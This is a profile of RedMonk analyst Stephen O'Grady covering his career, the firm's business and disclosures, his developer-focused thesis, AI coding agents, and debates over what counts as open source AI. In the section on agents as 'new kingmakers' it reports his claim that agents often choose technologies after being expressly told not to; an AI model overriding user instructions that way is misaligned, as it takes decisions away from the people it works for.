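# Stephen O'Grady, RedMonk co-founder: his career and his views on developers, open source and AI

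## Career before RedMonk, the firm and the tecosystems blog

Stephen O'Grady is an American industry analyst who studies the technology market and sells research and advice to the companies in it. In November 2002 he and James Governor founded RedMonk, a small firm that follows software developers, and he writes its blog *tecosystems*. His short book *The New Kingmakers* (2013) argues that developers decide which technology gets used. He also defends a strict meaning of "open source", which he discusses in the Changelog podcast episode *Open source is at a crossroads*. People now read him on AI because companies release AI models on very different terms and call many of them open, and he had already spent years arguing about what counts as open in software. His readers include the companies he writes about, and a good number of them pay RedMonk.

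Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the full conditions in the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet them, such as the Apache and MIT licences. Source-available software has public code, but its licence restricts some uses, often by barring rivals from selling the software as a hosted service, so it is not open source. In *Open and Closed*, O'Grady (2026) applied the same distinction to AI models. He does not count Meta's Llama models as open source because people can download them but the terms restrict what they may do with them.

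### From systems integration to Illuminata

O'Grady has a history degree from Williams College in Massachusetts. His RedMonk staff biography, *Stephen O'Grady*, then lists four employers without dates or job titles: Keane, Dialogos, Blue Hammock and Illuminata.

Keane, a Boston company founded in 1965, built and ran software for other organisations. Blue Hammock was a small consultancy. By the time Global Consultants, Inc. (2007) bought it, years after O'Grady had left, it specialised in data warehousing, pooling a company's records in one place for analysis. O'Grady notes only that Dialogos no longer exists. According to the biography accompanying his 2020 interview on Corey Quinn's podcast Screaming in the Cloud, he held senior posts at Keane and Blue Hammock, and designed and developed applications for systems integrators, which combine hardware and software from several suppliers into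 a working system.

That work gave him an example he has used since. In *Redmonk's Stephen O'Grady on developers, The New Kingmakers*, Haff (2013) recorded him describing a typical start-up of the late 1990s. It had to raise money before it could build anything, because it needed servers and an operating system from Sun, a database from Oracle and storage from a company such as EMC. By 2013 a similar start-up rented its servers from Amazon and ran Linux and MySQL, which cost nothing. Its developers no longer needed permission, because they didn't have to ask anyone for a budget.

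O'Grady's last employer before RedMonk was Illuminata, an analyst firm in Nashua, New Hampshire. According to the analyst directory Techra, it opened in 1993 and focused on large computing systems with many users. Gordon Haff, who conducted the 2013 interview, was a colleague there. According to a history of RedMonk by its staff, RedMonk (2022), O'Grady joined Governor's team at Illuminata in 2002, and both men resigned on 2 November that year for mostly macroeconomic reasons. They filed the papers for their own company that day, and it became a legal entity a month later.

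Governor formed the name RedMonk by combining Redmond, Microsoft's home, with Armonk, IBM's. He wanted to discuss it, but O'Grady, who had come from several dot-com start-ups with oddly spelled names, was content that clients would be able to spell it.

### An analyst firm for developers

O'Grady told Quinn that research takes up most of an analyst's job. Analysts talk to engineers, designers and database administrators, collect public data from the sites where programmers work, and meet many companies. From this they form a view on which technologies will gain users and which will lose them. Clients pay to learn what that view means for their own business. For example, O'Grady had recently published an article, free for anyone to read, on how a company might compete with Amazon, and companies then came to RedMonk to ask about their particular case. Clients also pay for the breadth of an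 analyst's contacts, since a company's competitors will rarely talk to it but do talk to analysts.

In 2002 most analyst firms wrote for executives, because executives decided which software to buy. By RedMonk's account, big vendors then sold software to a few senior managers in sales cycles of 18 months, and the managers imposed it on their developers. Analysts also measured a product by units shipped and revenue because, O'Grady told Quinn, software had once always cost money. A copy of Linux that an engineer downloaded for free added to neither number, so market reports missed a whole class of widely used software. He saw the same thing happen with cloud computing, when reports on server sales left out machines that analysts had no good way to track.

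RedMonk focused on engineers from the start. In ArnoldIT's *Exclusive Interview* (2011), O'Grady called the firm "practitioner-focused" rather than "buyer-focused", and cited Linux, the Apache web server and MySQL, which all spread from the bottom of organisations upwards. In *The Startup's Guide to Working With RedMonk*, written about 2018, he wrote that once enough people in a company use a technology, the chief information officer's approval is a formality.

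This history comes from a firm that competes with the ones it describes, and in the 2011 interview O'Grady said the analyst business had become a "protection racket". Buyer-focused research is still useful, however. As an engineer, Quinn had mocked the Magic Quadrant, a chart on which the large analyst firm Gartner places competing vendors, but he changed his mind after his work brought him into contact with the people who make buying decisions.

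### What RedMonk sells and what it gives away

RedMonk publishes its articles free and charges for its analysts' time. Governor (2005), in *RedMonk's Business Model*, wrote that almost all the clients were vendors. The firm gave free help to companies that only use technology, partly because talking to them made its advice more valuable to vendors. Clients generally subscribe. Around 2018 the standard package for a start-up cost $6,000 and included ten hours of consulting, plus a year of introductions to possible customers and partners, help with recruitment and comments to the press.

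A consultation is usually an hour-long video call. In one format that RedMonk (2026) offers, the client gives its sales presentation and the analysts interrupt to say which points to emphasize or play down. Clients may also ask for a quotation for a press release, though RedMonk does not promise a flattering one. Only clients may give reporters the analysts' names. Larger commissions, such as a market report or a strategy paper, stay private.

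The free articles bring in this business. O'Grady explained in the start-up guide that a thousand-word post can only sketch what a new product means, and many clients hire the firm to discuss a subject it has already covered in public. Readers may reuse the posts for non-commercial purposes, but a vendor that wants to use one in its marketing has to buy a licence, which RedMonk sells only after publication.

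In late 2010 the firm also began selling data through RedMonk Analytics, a subscription service built on sources such as the searches that led people to its website. After a year, the service reportedly had about a dozen subscribers, enough to cover the initial development costs. Licensing data from other companies had proved the hardest part. RedMonk remains small, with seven people listed on its *Team* page, four of them in research.

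O'Grady also runs a conference, the Monktoberfest, in Portland, Maine. It began with a tweet he posted in February 2011 about a technology conference with good beer, though he said in a follow-up that he had been "mostly kidding". The first one took place that October. The programme favours talks on technology and social life that other conferences have no place for. Vendors pay for much of it. RedMonk's *The 2018 Monktoberfest* (2018) thanked New Relic, a maker of monitoring software, for being lead sponsor of an event that gives sponsors neither speaking slots nor booths. IBM sponsored it too. The pandemic stopped the conference in 2020 and 2021, and RedMonk scheduled the fourteenth for 1 and 2 October 2026. Governor organises a sister event, Monki Gras.

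### Disclosure and the conflict of interest

O'Grady discloses which companies in an article are RedMonk clients. In the firm's newsletter, *RedMonk August 2026 Update*, O'Grady (2026) attached a note to an article on Meta's possible move into renting out computing power, listing Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oxide as clients. In his May 2026 comparison of open and closed AI models, he disclosed that Amazon, Google and IBM, which all have models in the comparison, are clients, and he named ten AI developers that are not, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

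A reader can use the two lists to check whether O'Grady's argument favours RedMonk's clients. His main conclusion, that closed models set the pace, shows no sign of this, since it is at least as favourable to Anthropic and OpenAI as to Google. His use of IBM's Granite models deserves a closer look, because two of his comparisons favour IBM, a client, over Meta, which is not one. To show how fast small models had improved, he compared a small Granite from May 2026, which scored 93% on a test of primary-school arithmetic, with a Llama of similar size from July 2023, which scored 15%. He also noted that a mid-sized Granite matched a Llama more than ten times as large on a programming test. He took this as proof that models with restricted licences do not outperform fully open ones, by which he means those under an OSI-approved licence. He warns in the same article that developers usually report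 such scores themselves. Still, his point about licences does not depend on IBM, because he also found that an older fully open model from Alibaba, another non-client, beat newer Llamas at mathematics.

RedMonk has rules against the most obvious conflicts of interest. Nobody can commission public research from it, and any company with a relevant product may brief its analysts for free. The founders decided to hold no shares in technology vendors, and O'Grady sold his Sun stock at a painful loss when they set up the firm. In *RedMonk is Brought To You By…*, a post from about November 2006, O'Grady thanked 26 clients by name and warned that RedMonk would criticise them as publicly as it praised them. Most of them compete with another client, so open favouritism would also be bad for business.

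The rules do less about what the analysts choose to write. Governor conceded in 2005 that although a firm that licenses articles after publication takes no commissions, its sales staff know what a vendor would like to see more of. Clients also get more briefings, so the analysts will tend to know their products better. A disclosure gives the client's name but not the fee or the advice, and outsiders have no way to look further. RedMonk refuses even its own clients a right to audit it, saying that it holds their competitors' secrets. It also gains whenever a vendor comes to believe that developers matter, because it sells help in reaching them, and a list of clients doesn't show that interest.

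### tecosystems and the language rankings

The earliest post by O'Grady that his colleagues could find, from May 2003, uses *Jurassic Park* to discuss copy protection. O'Grady (2012) wrote in *Ten Years of RedMonk* that blogging began "in earnest" in 2004. The motto of *tecosystems* is "because technology is just another ecosystem". In 2025, O'Grady wrote there about databases, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, AI coding tools, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the future of open source.

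His longer posts tend to open with history and then turn to data. The May 2026 article begins in the early decades of computing, when hardware was the valuable part and software was an open afterthought. Companies closed their software once it became the better source of profit. Since then, he argues, the lead has gone back and forth, with closed products ahead in operating systems and mobile phones and open ones ahead in web servers and programming languages. He then discusses AI models, with a page of warnings about benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), a series of charts and five conclusions. The history frames the question well, but it contains precedents for either side, so the answer has to come from the charts.

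He also revisits old forecasts. For RedMonk's tenth birthday, he listed his successful predictions year by year. In 2006, he correctly predicted that Red Hat would be the only pure open source company to pass a billion dollars in revenue, and that it would do so in 2012. Many of the other predictions are less specific, and he chose which ones to include. RedMonk is candid about timing in its saying, "we can tell you what will happen, we just can't tell you when", but forecasts without dates are hard to prove wrong.

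The best-known regular feature is the RedMonk Programming Language Rankings. Drew Conway and John Myles White devised the original exercise in late 2010, and RedMonk's version took its present form in September 2012. The rankings combine a measure of code with a measure of discussion. For code, RedMonk counts pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It credits each request to the project's main language and excludes copies of other projects. For discussion, it counts the language tags on questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. O'Grady's colleague Rachel Stephens wrote the GitHub queries and designed the Stack Overflow ones.

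O'Grady (2026), in *The RedMonk Programming Language Rankings*, put JavaScript first, then Python and Java, with PHP and C# tied for fourth. He offers the list as a hint of future adoption, not a measure of current use, and advises readers to look at broad tiers because the difference between neighbouring places often means nothing. The top of the table hardly changes because the counts accumulate over the years. AWS, a RedMonk client, sponsored the edition, though the ranking comes from a mechanical count that a sponsor has little room to influence.

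Both sources are now in doubt. Programmers who ask AI coding tools their questions no longer post them on Stack Overflow, so its tags grow more slowly and represent the profession less well. The language Zig, for example, ranks 58th by GitHub activity but 83rd by Stack Overflow tags. The GitHub figures for the second half of 2025 were also strangely low, even though AI tools were speeding up coding. O'Grady could not say whether the archive had lost data or programmers were putting less of their work in public projects. RedMonk used to publish the rankings about twice a year, but O'Grady's *Programming Languages* lists no edition between January 2025, published that June, and January 2026, published in April. O'Grady had expected AI tools to change which languages people use, since a developer who lets a model write the code has less need to know the language, but by April 2026 he could not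 see this change in the data.

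## The New Kingmakers and the claim that developers decide which technology is used

RedMonk had worked for years on the belief that developers matter more than executives before it called them the "new kingmakers". O'Grady (2013), in *The New Kingmakers, The Book*, dated the phrase to a post he wrote in September 2010. That post is almost certainly RedMonk's *Meet the New Kingmakers*, in which he credited the phrase to a commentator he called only Savio. The argument was at least five years older than the post. He repeated a passage from an earlier RedMonk article, which held that MySQL, a free database, succeeded largely because anyone could download it. According to the article, most developers with a new project preferred to start coding at once rather than go to the purchasing department.

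He was responding to a talk by Jeffrey Hammond of Forrester, a larger analyst firm, who had used surveys to show that open source was now mainstream in corporate computing. O'Grady agreed but thought the news was years old. The free tools that developers had picked were everywhere, and Apache alone served nearly 60% of the world's websites. He blamed Forrester's delay in noticing this on its main survey, which mostly covered chief information officers (CIOs), vice-presidents and directors, who are the last to hear what their staff use. The same objection applies to RedMonk, which listens mainly to developers and so is likely to hear that they decide which technology is used.

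### The book and its sponsor

O'Grady drafted *The New Kingmakers* on Sunday afternoons in the spring of 2012. He had just read *Race Against the Machine*, a 76-page book on automation by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and thought the developers' story would fit the same format. His book came to 48 pages. That September, *Developers The New Kingmakers* (Governor, 2012) used the book's title as shorthand for RedMonk's core thesis.

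O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, took on The New Kingmakers and found a sponsor in New Relic, which released it on 9 January 2013. Readers who registered with New Relic got a free copy, and the company was the only distributor until March, the month O'Reilly lists for the book. New Relic sold monitoring software to developers, so it stood to gain from the book's argument and from a list of interested readers. It was also a RedMonk client, as O'Grady said in the announcement. But he had finished a draft before O'Reilly found the sponsor, so New Relic did not commission the argument.

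O'Grady's argument starts with the cost of building software. In his example, a start-up in the late 1990s had to buy servers and software before it could build anything. According to O'Reilly's *How Did We Get Here*, an extract from the book, most developers had to ask an employer for the money, and whoever paid could choose the technology. O'Grady then names four changes that removed the need to ask for money.

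Open source freed developers from licence fees, and the cloud let them rent servers instead of buying them. chiefmartec's *The New Kingmakers are a rising force in marketing too* quotes a start-up executive's estimate that $10 would rent ten machines and a terabyte of storage for eight hours. The internet provided free training, through sites such as Stack Overflow, and a cheap way to reach customers. Seed-stage financing, meaning small investments in very young companies, covered the living costs of developers who wanted to leave their employer and build their own product.

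Suppose a developer at an insurance company wants to build a web page where customers can follow their claims. Under the old arrangement, the project waits for the company to purchase a database licence and a server, a wait Hammond put at eight weeks. Instead, the developer downloads MySQL, rents a few Amazon servers for the price of lunch and shows colleagues a working page within days. A department starts to use it, and customers' records accumulate in the database. By the time the CIO reviews the company's databases, all that remains to decide is whether to replace one that works. The company may then sign a support contract for MySQL without ever having compared it with Oracle.

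Governor (2026) recalls a real case of this kind in *Agents are choosing the software infrastructure now, and we're not really ready*. A bank executive had noticed MongoDB, another database that developers could download for free, "popping up everywhere in the organisation". The executive vowed not to run the bank on it, but Governor thought the bank already did.

### Does choosing a tool decide what a company buys?

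Churbuck (2014), in a review also titled *The New Kingmakers*, fully accepted the argument, writing that developers now made decisions once reserved for procurement teams and the CIO. In *Book Review* (January 2013), the software architect Richard Seroter agreed that developers were valuable and freer than ever, but he had not seen proof that they drove the success of established businesses.

O'Grady had offered four signs of a world run by developers: companies use a wider range of technologies, open source grows, standards written for commercial reasons fail to catch on, and vendors court developers openly. Seroter saw all four, but he knew of few companies where developers belonged to the groups that assess and adopt technology for the whole business. He wanted examples from government, health care or utilities rather than from Netflix and Spotify. He also asked who would maintain 18 databases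 once the developers who chose them moved on.

Seroter's doubt is justified, because all four signs would also appear if developers had gained the freedom to experiment while managers kept control of the large contracts. In the insurance example, the developer decides what the company uses, and so what it might later pay for, but cannot sign a contract. The company might also use MySQL forever without paying its makers. And a developer cannot try out some products alone, such as a payroll system for 20,000 employees. The consultancy BCG comes closer to O'Grady's view in *The Growing Influence of Developers in Enterprise Tech Sales*, where it calls developers "decision-makers who can seal—or kill—the deal". But BCG also says they have an "increasingly strong say" in purchases, which implies that other people still have one. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the book's, that developers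 decide which tools enter a company when the tools are free to try, and that this limits what managers can sensibly choose afterwards.

In 2010, O'Grady had called Oracle's continued success the most obvious exception. He explained it in October 2026 to Brandon Whichard, in The Enterprise AI Show's *The New, New Kingmakers*, saying that databases are the stickiest and riskiest part of a company's technology. A company could replace Sun's servers one at a time with cheaper machines running Linux, and later with rented ones. To leave Oracle, it had to move its live records and rewrite the programs that depended on them, and a mistake could lose the data. Developers therefore have the most power at the start of a project. Once the data is in place, the choice of database tends to last, whoever made it. This protected Oracle first and later MySQL, which Oracle acquired when it bought Sun in 2010.

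In *The New Kingmakers Then and Now*, published in October 2017, O'Grady wrote that nothing had invalidated the idea and that former sceptics took it for granted. He included a tweet in which Oracle's developer team repeated his phrase, though the tweet shows only that Oracle wanted developers to like it. He also described a drawback. When thousands of people choose for themselves, they choose differently, and a customer who once compared two or three vendors now faced four or five categories of product with several vendors in each. Businesses cope with change less well than individuals do, so he saw an opening for vendors who could package the technology and explain the choice. This partly answers Seroter's question about the 18 databases, because it implies that somebody would have to be paid to sort them out.

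### The Software Paradox

If developers adopt software because it's free, the companies that make it will struggle to charge for it. O'Grady's next book, *The Software Paradox* (2015), argues that software became harder to sell as it became more important to business. Both trends follow from *The New Kingmakers*. Free tools let developers put software into everything a company does, but they also led buyers to expect software for free, and a vendor that charges for a licence has to compete with a free download. Customers pay instead for things they can't download, such as the use of Amazon's servers. Many of the firms O'Grady advised faced this problem. His biography on the later book's website lists Dell, IBM, Red Hat and VMware among the vendors he had worked with.

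AI has made the problem worse, because a company can now have a program written instead of buying one. Early in 2026 investors sold software shares on that reasoning. In *Besieged*, O'Grady (2026) thought they had misunderstood what customers pay for. A company that buys personnel software also gets knowledge of employment rules around the world and some protection from liability. It can hire people who already know Salesforce or Workday, but nobody outside the company has used a system it built itself. Building its own copy also takes time it could spend on something its competitors lack. He expected companies to use AI mostly as an "Amdahl mug", a way to bargain for lower prices. IBM customers used to leave a mug from its rival Amdahl on the desk when the IBM salesman visited, hoping for a discount. O'Grady disclosed that Salesforce is a RedMonk client and Workday is not.

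### From builder to architect

O'Grady saw GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, a year before ChatGPT came out, but he told The Enterprise AI Show that he had not foreseen the step change in AI models' abilities in late 2025. In February 2026 he wrote in *Besieged* that coding agents, AI systems that write and test code over many steps with little supervision, were changing software development "almost certainly permanently". People who had predicted that AI would handle only routine code had been wrong, and some professional developers were already shipping code that no human had read.

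He compares the change to house building. Developers used to frame the walls and cut the stairs, and many now see themselves as architects, who decide where the walls go. Some enjoy the new power, but others feel that a rare skill they worked hard to learn has lost its value. The work doesn't shrink either, because people tend to fill the time they save with more of it. For developers who mainly check what agents produce, the comparison makes the job sound better than it is, and O'Grady told Whichard that this "human in the loop" role is one of the weaker possible outcomes. Dubey, who runs a small web agency where agents write much of the code, likewise warns in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code* (2026) against turning capable people into "tired reviewers". How much checking remains will depend on the product. O'Grady expects that nobody will read the code of some disposable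 apps, while medical imaging, aviation and defence will still need real oversight.

Maintainers, who run open source projects and decide which changes to accept, felt the strain from AI early. Outside contributions used to take effort, which kept their number down. Mitchell Hashimoto, who runs the Ghostty project, estimated that AI had increased incoming requests and contributions tenfold, and that most of them were useless. Ghostty restricted AI contributions and banned people who ignored the policy, and Hashimoto built a system called Vouch to limit who may contribute. Other maintainers considered refusing outside contributions altogether. The developer Angie Jones thought such rules excessive and wanted projects to give responsible users of AI a proper way to contribute.

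### How much open source code AI writes

In July, in *Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, O'Grady (2026) tried to measure how much of this code projects accept. He chose 15 widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large numbers of contributors, and favoured those written in C so that the groups would be comparable. He took the data directly from GitHub because the archive he had used for the language rankings had lost a good deal of data since 2025. He counted the commits, or recorded changes to the code, that carried a machine-readable sign of AI, either a line naming an AI tool as co-author or an autonomous agent as the author.

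Of about 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026, only dozens (less than 1%) carried such a sign. Almost half of the projects had none. AI assistance was more common than fully autonomous work, and people were contributing as much as before.

O'Grady calls the figure a minimum, because developers can submit AI-written code without disclosing it, and expects it to rise. The sample also leans towards old, critical projects with cautious maintainers. It excludes Bun, a JavaScript tool that has shifted from mostly human to mostly machine authors.

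Amplifying's *Languages*, a broader count based on the marks that coding agents leave on pull requests, put the agents' share of requests at 19.4% across 32 programming languages. A version with one more month of data gives 30.1%. The number of marked requests rose from 3.4 million to 9 million between the two versions, so the tracker had probably also changed its coverage, and neither percentage is reliable. Still, the gap between these figures and O'Grady's 1% is too large to be a counting error. A pull request is only a proposal, and most are for projects far less demanding than O'Grady's 15. He suspects that AI code is scarce in his 15 projects because maintainers do not let it in.

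### More code, but not much more software

If maintainers delay code, similar delays may occur inside companies. When Whichard asked O'Grady why individual developers feel superhuman while their organisations see little gain, he pointed to downstream bottlenecks, such as maintainers who cannot keep up with pull requests.

Dubey sums up the data on AI coding as "far more code, only a little more shipped software". O'Grady's explanation predicts this, though the data doesn't prove him right. Review and testing may well be delaying releases, but developers may also be putting more code into each release or writing code that isn't worth releasing.

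O'Grady borrows an example from the economist James Bessen to show that automation's effect on employment is hard to predict. Cash machines took over the bank teller's main task, yet the number of tellers grew, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. O'Grady asks what would happen if the world had ten times as much software. Programmers would do as well as the tellers did only if people wanted that much more software.

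### Whether agents now make the choices

On 16 September 2026 O'Grady extended the thesis in a post called *Agents: The new, New Kingmakers*. In the passages that Governor quoted the same day, he writes that agents, as well as writing the code, often choose the programming language, the libraries and even the fonts, and that they often pick a technology after being expressly told not to. He concludes that power in the industry, which had tilted towards developers, is "now shifting towards agents".

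Developers would inherit technology choices from agents, much as CIOs inherited them from developers in 2013. For example, a developer might ask an agent for a web page to track insurance claims without mentioning a database. The agent picks one, the page works, and the developer ends up using that database.

O'Grady expects vendors to go different ways. In some markets people will still do the work with AI's help, and in others only agents will use the product. He told Whichard that he expects the agent business to grow fastest because it scales the way the cloud did. He warns buyers about vendors who have merely added AI to an old product on their marketing department's advice.

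The evidence so far shows that agents do a lot of work, but it is less clear whether they choose the technology they use. Governor points to two hosting companies, Fly and Render. Fly is a new RedMonk client, and one of its investors praises it for giving agents "real computers". Render's customers have created far more paid services since January 2026. Agents may well have set up many of those services, but a person could have chosen Render first. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 60% of survey respondents said they block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. They could still let agents choose libraries, since blocking those changes doesn't necessarily mean reviewing every line of code.

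The programmer Simon Willison has found agents easier to steer than O'Grady suggests. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, he reports excellent results with tools too new to be in the models' training data, just by telling the agent to read the instructions first. In an existing project, agents follow the patterns already there. O'Grady's own language rankings had shown no effect from AI by April. An agent probably has the most influence when a developer starts a new project and has no preference, and even then its choices come partly from what developers wrote in the past. Governor wonders what will happen to those choices as people write fewer blog posts and Stack Overflow answers for the models to learn from.

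Companies also have reasons to keep control. O'Grady told Whichard that letting an agent act without restrictions is harder than it sounds, because people think to forbid deleting a database but not, for example, copying copyrighted player photographs from a baseball website. Cost is another reason. In *Besieged* he mentions a developer who cut a monthly AI bill from about $2,600 to $100, still $100 more than developers used to spend on tools, and a manager who was budgeting $1,000 to $2,000 a month for each team member. The developers in his book gained their power because they no longer had to ask anyone for money. At these prices many of them will have to ask again, and whoever approves the bill will influence which agent they use.

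## What may be called open source, from software licences to AI models

The developers in O'Grady's book could build on a free database without asking permission, because its licence was open source. Several companies that made such databases later withdrew that freedom. MongoDB changed its licence in October 2018 and Redis in March 2024. Both complained that a cloud provider such as Amazon could take the free code, sell it as a service and keep the revenue, while the company that had paid for much of the work earned nothing from it.

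MongoDB replaced the AGPL with a licence it wrote itself, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The AGPL is an open source licence under which anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network must share the modified code with its users. Under the SSPL, a company that sells the program as a service must also publish the software it uses to run the service, including its tools for backup and monitoring. No large cloud provider is likely to publish that much code, so in practice the licence keeps them from selling the program as a service. MongoDB considered the SSPL's requirement a stronger form of the AGPL's and asked the OSI to approve the licence, but withdrew the request in 2019. The OSI has since said that the SSPL is not open source.

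The vendors have a good argument. Somebody has to pay the programmers, and O'Grady himself had explained in *The Software Paradox* why customers would rather pay for Amazon's servers than for a licence. If all the money goes to the company that runs the servers, the software that everyone relies on may stop improving.

### The case for a strict term

In RedMonk's *Why Open Source Matters* (2023), O'Grady wrote that vendors should be free to choose any licence, including a fully closed one, as long as they don't call the result open source when it isn't. They could say "source available" or "shared source" instead. Many prefer "open source" because developers trust it, so they get its marketing benefit while keeping the exclusivity of a restricted licence. Their complaint about cloud providers may justify restricting the code, but it doesn't justify still calling it open source.

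He was answering the columnist Matt Asay, who had written that whether something is open source "doesn't really matter". People often defend that view by saying that developers don't care about licences. O'Grady agreed that they don't, which is a difficulty for his position because he also says developers decide which technology gets used. He replied that developers can ignore licences because the open source definition spares them from checking whether their company has too many users or too much revenue to use the software.

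O'Grady conceded that one restricted licence does little harm, but he borrowed a test from Kant and asked what would happen if every project had one. Suppose a company's product contains 200 components. At present, a developer can look up each licence on the OSI's list. If every supplier wrote its own terms, one might forbid competing products and another might charge above a certain number of users. A lawyer would have to read all 200 licences, check that they were compatible, and review them again whenever a supplier changed its terms, as some vendors had already done more than once. O'Grady thought it would be worse still if people kept calling all these licences "open source", because users could no longer tell which components were safe.

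This argument depends on restricted licences becoming common, and in software they haven't. For RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), O'Grady compared data from GitHub and from the repositories where programmers publish reusable code packages. Source-available licences were too rare to measure. The larger change came sometime between 2014 and 2017, when permissive open source licences, which let people reuse code in closed products, overtook copyleft ones, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open. The permissive share on GitHub fell from 82% in 2022 to 73% in 2025, but O'Grady suspects a sampling problem because the package data shows no such fall.

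A count of this kind gives MongoDB no more weight than a hobby project, and at least 80% of the projects on GitHub probably have no licence at all. O'Grady accepts that the restricted licences still matter because of the products that use them, such as MongoDB and Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. Elastic, which makes a search engine, and Redis have returned to open source by adopting the AGPL, Redis in May 2025. By then, Redis's restricted licence had led cloud providers, including Amazon and Google, to back Valkey, a free copy that developers had started from the last open source version of Redis, instead of paying for Redis.

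A strict definition suits Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all RedMonk clients, because the restrictions are aimed at companies like them. But in his 2023 article O'Grady criticised Red Hat, another client, for "flirting with the limits" of what its licences allowed.

### Llama and Gemma

Meta released the AI model Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source. Anyone could download it, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model. O'Grady asked readers to imagine a version of Linux that Facebook could use but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not.

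Meta's defenders replied that nobody had yet defined open source AI, and some columnists blamed the OSI for the delay. O'Grady answered them on his blog on 26 February 2024 (RedMonk, *AI*, 2024). He admitted that he could not say whether an open source model would have to include its training data or whether the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would be enough. But he argued that any definition would rule out limits on revenue or the number of users, so a model released with such limits could already be said not to be open source.

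When Google released its Gemma models that month, it called them open and explained why it would not call them open source. O'Grady praised the choice and pointed out that Google had lost nothing by it, since people still received Gemma as an open model. Some of the press called it open source anyway. Google was a client, but O'Grady praised only its choice of words and was clear that Gemma was not open source.

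### The Narrows Bridge

The OSI, meanwhile, was drafting its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). In *The Narrows Bridge*, published by RedMonk on 22 October 2024, days before the definition came out, O'Grady urged the organisation to drop the idea. He took the title from a suspension bridge in Washington state that swayed in the wind from the start of construction and collapsed four months after it opened in 1940. Months of watching AI projects and talking to experts had convinced him that the term "open source" should not be extended to AI at all.

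Source code is a single, well-defined kind of thing, whereas an AI model combines code with training data, weights and embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that represent text, images or other data. The code is usually not the most important part, and it isn't clear that copyright, on which open source licences rest, covers the numbers. A definition that tried to cover all of this would have to compromise. O'Grady worried most that people would then lose faith in the original definition of open source too, although nothing was wrong with it.

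He also thought the OSI would lose the public argument. The OSI sorted training data into four classes: open, public, obtainable and unshareable. The distinctions made sense, since a developer cannot publish the medical records behind a model that detects cancer, but they took a long time to explain. Critics could say in one sentence that the old definition required all the source code and the new one did not require all the data. O'Grady thought this objection was weaker than it sounded, because even with all the data for a large model, only two or three organisations could build a replacement, but he doubted that readers would follow the argument that far.

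He also did not expect a new definition to restrain Meta, which had ignored the old one. He proposed a new name instead, as software companies that wanted commercial protections had done when they settled on "Fair Source". Purists could then defend "open source" for code alone, and model developers could agree on workable rules for data without anyone accusing them of betraying a principle. He suggested "Public AI" but did not mind which name people chose. Mark Collier, who took part in the drafting, had said that the group "started with a name" and set out to define it, which O'Grady thought was the wrong way to begin.

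O'Grady's argument about explanation is weaker than the rest because it also applies to his own proposal. A new name would need rules about data too, and somebody would have to explain them. His fear for the term "open source" is a stronger argument, because a failed definition of "Public AI" would not have damaged software licences.

### What counts as the source of a model

The Open Source Initiative released its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. For an AI system to qualify as open source, its developer must publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not release the data itself.

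The original Open Source Definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. The OSI and its critics disagree about what that form is for an AI model. The OSI said AI researchers had told it that the weights matter more than the data, and this is often true in practice. A hospital that wants a model to summarise its notes can continue training the weights on those notes without the original data. The critics, whom O'Grady calls idealists or purists, regard the data as part of the source. Without it, nobody can reproduce the model independently or do some kinds of research, such as checking whether the model was trained on a test's questions.

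O'Grady agrees with neither side, because he thinks the comparison with source code fails. In RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (June 2026), he called both positions legitimate and concluded that no single definition could satisfy both. The previous month, after an open source conference, RedMonk had published his observation that there was still no consensus on data licences, or even on who should settle the matter.

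The critics' position is closest to what open source means in software, where anyone can rebuild a program from its source. But it would exclude models trained on private records, even if their developers released everything else. The OSI's version allows such models, but the public then has to trust a description of data it can't inspect.

### Sorting three models

In a May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, O'Grady divided downloadable models into two groups. He called a model "fully open" if it had an OSI-approved licence, and "open weight" if it was mostly open but had restrictions on use, with Llama as the usual example. His definition of "open weight" is narrower than the common one, which covers any model with downloadable weights.

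Less than three weeks later, O'Grady discussed a different scheme, set out in a G7 paper on AI openness that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) helped to prepare. The paper treats openness as a spectrum, and O'Grady summarised its four labels. "Weights Available" means that people can download the model but the licence restricts its use. "Open Weights" means that the weights and code are under an OSI-approved licence. "Open Source AI" adds the full training code, and the top label adds the data.

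Three models show how the schemes differ. Llama has a restricted licence. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence. The research institute Ai2 publishes OLMo's data, code and weights, and the weights are also under the Apache licence.

| Model | O'Grady, May 2026 | OSAID | G7 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Open weight | Fails | Weights Available |
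| Qwen 3.8-Max, 27B | Fully open | Fails | Open Weights |
| OLMo | Fully open | Passes | Open Source AI with Open Data |

Llama fails the OSAID because of its licence restrictions, and it would fail even without them because Meta has not released the full training code. Qwen fails because its full training code has not been released either. O'Grady found in June that none of the models in his sample, which included earlier Qwen models, came with that code. OLMo passes, and the OSI named it as a passing example when testing the definition.

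"Fully open" therefore covers both a model whose training anyone can examine and one whose training is largely unknown. This is hard to reconcile with O'Grady's strictness about software. If a company put an Apache licence on a finished program but withheld the source code, nobody would call the program open source, and "fully open" would sound odd too. In May, O'Grady considered the licence but not what the developer had left out.

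He has a partial defence, because he avoided calling Qwen open source and had argued since 2024 that "open" and "open source" mean different things. The test also detects what bothered him most about Llama, which was a company deciding who may use its model. But "fully" implies more than the test checks, and he said in the same passage that restrictions kept the other group "from being called open source", which implies that the fully open group could be called that.

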